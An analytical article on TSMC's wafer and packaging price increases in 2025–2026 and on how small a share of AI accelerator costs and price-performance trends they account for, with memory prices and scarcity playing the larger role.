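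Most of the difference comes from a change in the mix of wafers TSMC sells. In 2025, 5 nm brought in 36% of its wafer revenue and 3 nm another 24%. Neither was in mass production in 2019, so 60% of 2025 wafer revenue came from expensive wafers that were not in the 2019 average.

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that average wafer prices rose around 20% in 2025, for the second year in a row (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He asked whether this was the new normal. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, replied that every new node has a higher price, so the average would keep rising.

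A rough calculation supports Huang. Morgan Stanley expected 2025 price increases of at most 10% on 5 nm and 4% on 3 nm. Weighted by those nodes' shares of revenue, and assuming other prices stayed the same, these amount to a like-for-like increase of only 4–5% across TSMC's wafers. Unless the bank's forecasts were far too low, mix accounts for about three-quarters of Simpson's 20% increase.

SemiAnalysis also finds that TSMC's cost of goods sold rose 78% while the average price rose 133%, so cost's share of the average price has fallen by about a quarter since 2019. The mix effect inflates both increases because an N3 wafer costs more to make than an N7 one, so the gap between them does not measure how much TSMC marked up any particular wafer.

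### Costs, currency, scarcity and market power

In January, Wei passed a question about prices to Huang, calling it "a tough question". Huang said price increases over the last few years had been just enough to cover inflation in tools, materials and labour. He credited higher profits to full factories, more wafers from the same equipment, and moving capacity between nodes, for example by converting N5 tools to N3.

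TSMC's gross margin has meanwhile widened from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). 张 writes in *台积电法说会* that it slipped to 66.4% the following quarter because new nodes start with low margins and 2 nm had grown from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue.

Price increases alone cannot explain the rise in TSMC's margin. If TSMC had raised every price by 10% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 and its costs had not changed, its margin would have risen from 59.5% to 63.2%, little more than half the actual gain. So Huang is probably right that utilisation and productivity matter a lot. But his account also means that TSMC kept those savings and passed the inflation on. Although rising costs give a company a reason to charge more, they don't explain how it can do so while its margin grows.

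The cost of new factories is a better argument for the increases, because current margins partly reflect old equipment. In January Huang said that each unit of N2 capacity takes substantially more investment than N3, and that A14 will take more still. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. A 7.5% increase on the 5 nm and 3 nm families, which account for about 60% of wafer revenue, would bring in about $5.5 billion more a year, or about 9% of the 2026 budget. Tom's Hardware estimated $9 billion, but that would require the increase to apply to all of TSMC's revenue.

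Exchange rates mattered to TSMC's pricing in 2025 but much less afterwards. TSMC earns mostly US dollars and has large costs in Taiwan dollars, so a stronger Taiwan dollar reduces its margin. In 2025 its revenue grew 35.9% in US dollars but only 31.6% in Taiwan dollars. Zuhair, in *TSMC's Chip Prices Expected to Climb Beyond Initial Estimates Amid Massive Demand*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of a 3% yearly increase on the most advanced nodes, or more if TSMC passed the currency effect on to customers. The Taiwan dollar has since weakened. TSMC assumed 30.6 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar for the last quarter of 2025 and 31.8 for the same quarter of 2026, so currency can't explain the price increases reported for 2026 and 2027.

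The remaining explanations are scarce capacity and market power, and the structure of the increases suggests both. Processing an N3 wafer should cost TSMC about the same whether it carries phone chips or AI chips, yet the reported 2026 increase was twice as large for AI chips. The 2027 surcharge applies only to volume beyond a customer's commitment, as it would if TSMC were rationing scarce capacity. The shortage should outlast these increases. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and Wei said in January that the year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

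Customers also have few alternatives to TSMC. J.P. Morgan doubts that Intel will gain much from TSMC's higher prices. Supply-chain sources told DigiTimes after the October 2026 earnings call that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

Wei presents the policy as restraint. At the June shareholder meeting, he said he would "like" to raise prices as memory makers had. In July, he told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a higher margin is always better, but that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five because its customers could not survive that. He also said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin.

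TSMC has raised prices much less than memory makers have during the shortage, and it negotiated its 2027 increases half a year ahead. This restraint also serves TSMC's interest, since a sudden increase would give customers a reason to accept the trouble of moving to Samsung or Intel. Most plausibly, rising costs set the minimum increase, scarcity and weak competition let TSMC go above it, and concern for long-term customer relationships keeps increases near 10% a year for most orders.

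### CoWoS packaging

TSMC also prices CoWoS per wafer, with each wafer holding finished logic dies and memory stacks on a connecting layer. Epoch AI assumes $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S, which connects the dies through one large piece of silicon, and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges set in an organic layer. The mix effect applies again, because at those prices a customer who moves from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L pays about 42% more per wafer even if TSMC changes neither price.

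Morgan Stanley expected CoWoS prices to rise 20% over 2025 and 2026, or about 9.5% a year, while Zuhair gives Goldman Sachs's forecast as 5% for one year. If Epoch AI's $17,000 price for CoWoS-L predates 2025, a 20% increase would raise it to about $20,400. DIGITIMES's *從漲價信到AI戰局定價權 轉單傳言對台積電僅是「小打小鬧」* (2026) mentions market talk of further packaging price increases in late 2026 and 2027 but gives no percentages.

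Packaging is as scarce as N3. When an analyst asked in July about EMIB-T, Intel's competing technology, Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight it was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed the alternative because chips packaged elsewhere still need wafers, which are most of TSMC's business. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, up from about 8% the year before. TSMC therefore loses more from a packaging shortage than it could gain by charging more during one. If EMIB-T works well, customers will also have an alternative for packaging that they lack for N3 wafers. Both are reasons to expect CoWoS prices to rise more slowly than N3 prices once packaging capacity catches up with demand.

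### The Arizona premium

Wafers from TSMC's factory in Arizona cost more than the same wafers from Taiwan. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, put the difference at 5–20% in 2025, and AMD has accepted it. Tom's Hardware gives roughly 15%. DigiTimes reported that the 2026 increases would apply equally at every site, which keeps the premium in place. With a 15% premium and a 10% annual increase, a customer who bought N4 wafers for AI chips in Taiwan in 2025 and moved to Arizona in 2026 would pay 26.5% more (1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265).

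TSMC's gross margin gives a partial indication of what production in Arizona costs the company, which the price premium doesn't show. In January Huang expected new overseas factories to reduce the margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in their early stages. By October the estimate for 2026 was close to 2 points because of TSMC's larger overall size and cost savings, but Huang expected a reduction of 3 to 4 points in the following years as more American factories start up.

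TSMC's margin can fall even if higher prices cover the full extra cost of producing overseas. If a wafer sells for $100 in Taiwan and costs $34 to make, TSMC earns $66, a 66% margin. If Arizona production adds $15 to both the cost and the price, TSMC still earns $66, but its margin falls to about 57%. For that gap to lower the whole company's margin by 2 points, the new overseas factories would have to earn about 23% of its revenue, which is implausible because only one Arizona factory and one in Japan had reached volume production at the start of 2026. The extra cost is therefore probably well above 15% of the Taiwan price for now, with the premium covering only part of it. Part of the margin decline may come from Japan, where the factory makes less profitable mature chips, and the cost per wafer in Arizona should fall as output grows.

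J.P. Morgan ties its forecast for 2027 to the cost of TSMC's overseas expansion, which would mean that customers who buy only Taiwanese wafers help pay the rest of Arizona's costs. TSMC may be moving toward a larger premium for American-made wafers, which would shift more of those costs to the customers who buy them. On the October call, Wei described pricing as flexible, depending on the technology and where TSMC makes the wafer, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, a Taiwanese news report that paraphrases him. The costs are growing, because TSMC's planned investment in Arizona reached $265 billion in July 2026.

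## What wafer prices mean for the cost and price-performance of AI chips

If wafer prices keep rising by 5–10% a year, the computing power that a dollar buys might be expected to grow more slowly. The argument for that has three premises:

1. Wafers are a large part of what an AI accelerator costs.
2. Chip designers such as Nvidia pass the increases on to their customers.
3. Price-performance, the computing performance per dollar of purchase price, improves mainly because transistors get cheaper.

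### The wafer's share of an accelerator

The cost of a working die depends on the wafer price P, the number of dies per wafer n and the yield Y:

die cost = P ÷ (n × Y)

A standard approximation for n, the number of dies per wafer, is πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Nvidia's B200 has two dies of about 800 mm² each, and the formula gives about 65 dies of that size per 300 mm wafer.

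Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a most likely yield of 60%. One working die then costs $17,000 ÷ (65 × 0.6) = $436, and the pair costs about $870. The yield is less certain than the wafer price. The pair costs about $1,310 with a 40% yield and $750 with a 70% yield, the ends of Epoch AI's range. Raising the yield from 60% to 66% would cancel a 10% increase in the wafer price.

The whole module costs far more than its logic dies. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 to HBM, $1,100 to packaging and about $900 to logic. Packages that fail add about $1,000 (range $420 to $1,700), because Nvidia can't recover the dies and memory inside them. Power delivery, the circuit board and assembly account for the remaining $500 or so.

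A 10% increase in the wafer price therefore adds about $87 to the B200's production cost, or 1.4%. Epoch AI's loss estimate implies that about 79% of packages work, so including the failed packages raises the increase to about $110 per finished module, or 1.7%. Both amounts are less than 0.4% of the sale price of $30,000 to $40,000. Even doubling the wafer price would add only about $1,100 per module.

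The B200 is fairly typical. Epoch AI made similar estimates for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and weighted them by the number of chips produced.

| Component | Share of cost, Q1 2024 | Share of cost, Q4 2025 | 2025 range, varying this cost only | 2025 range, varying all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
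| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

The last column is a deliberately extreme case, with one component at one end of its range and all the others at the opposite end. Even there, logic is only 19% of the cost, so a 10% increase in wafer prices would add 1.9%. Logic and packaging, the components for which most of the money goes to TSMC, fell from 33% to 28% of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025. Yearly spending on components grew by $30 billion, of which memory accounted for about $20 billion.

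### Rubin and the price of memory

TSMC makes Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, on N3. If Rubin has the same silicon area and yield as the B200, and N3 wafers cost $27,000 (the top of the range reported in late 2025), its logic dies would cost about $1,385, or $510 more than the B200's.

Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and that a rack of 72 will cost $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The bank's table is labelled a bill of materials, but its figures are the prices cloud companies pay, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. At an extra $510 per GPU, the more expensive logic dies would add about $37,000 per rack, which is 1% of the $3.8 million increase. If Nvidia earned a 75% margin on them,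 they would account for 4% of the increase.

Memory explains much more. Epoch AI priced the B200's HBM at $14 to $17 per gigabyte. *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. Bernstein says Morgan Stanley's rack price is consistent with only about $16.60 per gigabyte, which it considers out of date. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 GB, so the difference between $53 and $16.60 adds up to about $10,500 per GPU, more than seven times the estimated cost of its logic dies.

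Bernstein's figure is a forecast, and contract prices for memory vary between customers. Estimates of Rubin's production cost also conflict. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports a cost of $38,902 for a Superchip, which combines two Rubin GPUs with a processor, including $24,297 (62%) for memory. A report relayed by TrendForce in July 2026 puts memory at about 29% of a $2.1 million system. At Digital Citizen's figure, the 36 Superchips in a rack would contain about $875,000 of memory, or 42% of $2.1 million, so the two estimates must use different memory prices or count different parts. Wafers are a small share of the cost in both. At $1,385 per GPU, logic dies would be about 7% of the Superchip's cost.

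### Who pays for an increase

How much of a wafer price increase reaches the buyer depends on how the chip's designer sets prices. A B200 that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000 earns Nvidia a margin of 80%. For the $87 increase, there are three simple cases:

- If Nvidia absorbs it, the price stays the same and the margin falls to 79.7%.
- If Nvidia passes on the $87 and no more, the price rises by 0.3%.
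- If Nvidia keeps its margin at 80%, it has to charge five dollars for every extra dollar of cost. The price then rises by about $435, or 1.4%.

Nvidia's company-wide margin was about 73% when Epoch AI made the estimate. It was below 80% because most Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks that include lower-margin parts. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. TSMC and the memory makers raised prices during that year, so Nvidia must have passed the increases on or offset them elsewhere.

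Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Wafer prices can't be the main cause. Nvidia's production costs are about 25% of its revenue, and if logic dies are 13% of those costs, a 10% increase in wafer prices would lower the margin by only about a third of a percentage point. More expensive memory and the start of Rubin production are more likely causes.

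Nvidia seems willing to pass on large cost increases. In August, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that prices of Nvidia-based servers would rise by more than 15% for some of the biggest customers in early 2027. The increase covers existing Grace Blackwell systems as well as Rubin, and its size depends partly on how much memory a system contains. Bernstein's higher HBM price adds about $755,000 to the cost of a rack, but its rack price is $1.3 million higher than Morgan Stanley's. Unless Bernstein also raised its estimates for other parts, this implies that Nvidia would add a markup to the extra memory cost.

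Wafer prices affect the price of custom chips more than the price of Nvidia's. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, and buy them from manufacturing partners at production cost plus a margin that is typically lower than Nvidia's. If logic is 13% of a TPU's production cost, a 10% increase in wafer prices could raise what Google pays by up to 1.3%, though the partner's margin makes the true figure somewhat lower. That upper limit is almost five times the effect on a B200 buyer if Nvidia passes on only its added cost.

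That hardly changes the case for custom chips. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, Nvidia's main accelerator before Blackwell, while Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much. The comparison favors Google because it uses Google's own cost for a TPU but the price Nvidia's customers pay for a GPU.

### More performance on the same node

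Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 accelerators, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Performance is the highest number of operations per second on the chip's specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the 12 quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, partly because Google's TPUs made up an unusually large share of spending at the start.

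Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200, whose prices fell slowly. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, even though Morgan Stanley had expected wafer prices on N4 and N5 to rise by up to 10% that year. The timing of these gains matches Nvidia's product launches much more closely than changes in wafer prices.

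Blackwell is also the clearest evidence that price-performance can improve without cheaper transistors. TSMC makes it on the same N5 family as the H100, yet the GB200 version offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 2.33 times. Part of the gain came from using two large logic dies instead of the H100's one. At $17,000 per wafer, the second die costs less than $450, which is small next to a price of more than $30,000. The extra memory and packaging cost more than the die, but Nvidia could still add performance faster than it raised the price.

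If wafer prices rose 10% and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, that year's growth in price-performance would fall from 49% to about 48.6%. If Nvidia kept its percentage margin, growth would fall to about 47%. Both changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the 49% figure.

### When the cost of transistors starts to matter

Designers can't repeat every part of the Blackwell improvement. Each B200 die is already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so making the chip larger on the same node means joining more dies, with more packaging and usually more memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also warns that lower numerical precision, one of the main past sources of improvement, is nearly used up. Halving the bits in each operand roughly doubles a chip's speed, but common AI formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

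If that trend ended, users would lose more than the 49% figure would show. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score. Users whose models work at lower precision have therefore gained more than 49% a year, and they will lose the extra gain when formats stop shrinking.

Future gains will then depend more on N3 and N2, where the cost per transistor is roughly flat or rising for many customers. A simple projection of the effect assumes that logic cost per unit of performance stops falling, while the rest of the price per unit of performance keeps falling fast enough to give 49% growth in price-performance by itself. Logic is now about 2.7% of a B200's price.

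| Type of chip | Logic's share of the price at the start | Average growth, years 1–5 | Average growth, years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at Nvidia's margin | 2.7% | 44% a year | 29% a year |
| Bought at production cost | 13% | 32% a year | 11% a year |

The pessimistic argument is much stronger over ten years than over one. As everything else gets cheaper, a cost that doesn't fall becomes a larger share of the total, and for custom chips this happens within a few years. However, the projection depends on the artificial assumption that memory and packaging keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Memory prices are rising, and for now memory is the bigger obstacle.

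Even at extreme wafer prices, wafers would make up a small share of an AI chip's price in the near term. At the rumoured $45,000 for an A16 wafer and a yield of only 40%, two dies the size of the B200's would cost about $3,460, or 6% of Rubin's estimated price.

### Peak performance and useful performance

Specification sheets list a chip's theoretical peak performance. Its actual speed also depends on software, networking and memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory). Running a large language model often leaves the arithmetic circuits idle while data moves to and from memory, so a chip with more peak performance per dollar may not produce proportionally more text per dollar.

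Nvidia originally listed 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each Rubin GPU. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) found that the figure had dropped to 19.2, while the headline computing speed stayed the same. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) also reports cuts to the bandwidth of the memory and of the links between GPUs. At $55,000 per GPU, the cost of each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth rises from $2,500 to about $2,860, an increase that Epoch AI's method would not record.

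Expensive memory gives designers a reason to include less of it. Nvidia is reportedly moving Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight because of rising costs (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). It may also halve the memory attached to the processors in a Rubin rack, from about 55 to 28 terabytes, according to the July report relayed by TrendForce. Such cuts hold down the purchase price without lowering peak performance, but workloads that need the memory will run less efficiently.

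### Scarcity and what buyers pay

Buyers can face higher prices even when production costs barely change. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production replaced electric power in 2026 as the tightest limit on new AI computing capacity. Utilisation of TSMC's 3 nm lines rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it.

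Much of CNAS's evidence comes from executives, some of whom benefit when investors believe that demand is unlimited. Rental prices are more convincing. CNAS cites data from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis showing that in spring 2026, renting an H100, a previous-generation chip, cost more than it had several years earlier. Silicon Data's index for the B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to more than $5.04 in mid-March. For a company that rents B200s, that increase of nearly 15% reduced computing power per dollar far more than a 10% wafer price increase would.

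Scarcity has such a large effect because the finished chips are worth far more than the wafers. After losses in manufacturing and packaging, a $17,000 wafer provides the logic for about 15 B200s, which sell for $450,000 to $600,000 in total. Even allowing for the cost of memory and packaging, a designer that is short of wafers loses far more in sales than the missing wafers would have cost. Scarcity also limits how much of a wafer price increase reaches buyers. When supply is fixed, chip prices depend mostly on what buyers are willing to pay, so Nvidia can charge the same whether its wafers cost $17,000 or $20,000. A higher wafer price then mainly moves profit from Nvidia to TSMC.

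More wafers would bring prices down. Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers of AI accelerators used only about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025. CNAS says that AI companies used to get more capacity by outbidding phone makers. That is becoming harder because production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold each year and TSMC holds some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even if they pay less.

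Higher wafer prices could ease the shortage if they led TSMC to build more factories. CNAS blames the shortage partly on low investment, since TSMC spent less on factories and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. But it attributes TSMC's caution to fear that AI demand would collapse, and a higher price today does little to reduce that risk. Long-term orders may reduce it more. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, although these cover memory and other parts as well as wafers. Wei told analysts in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027.
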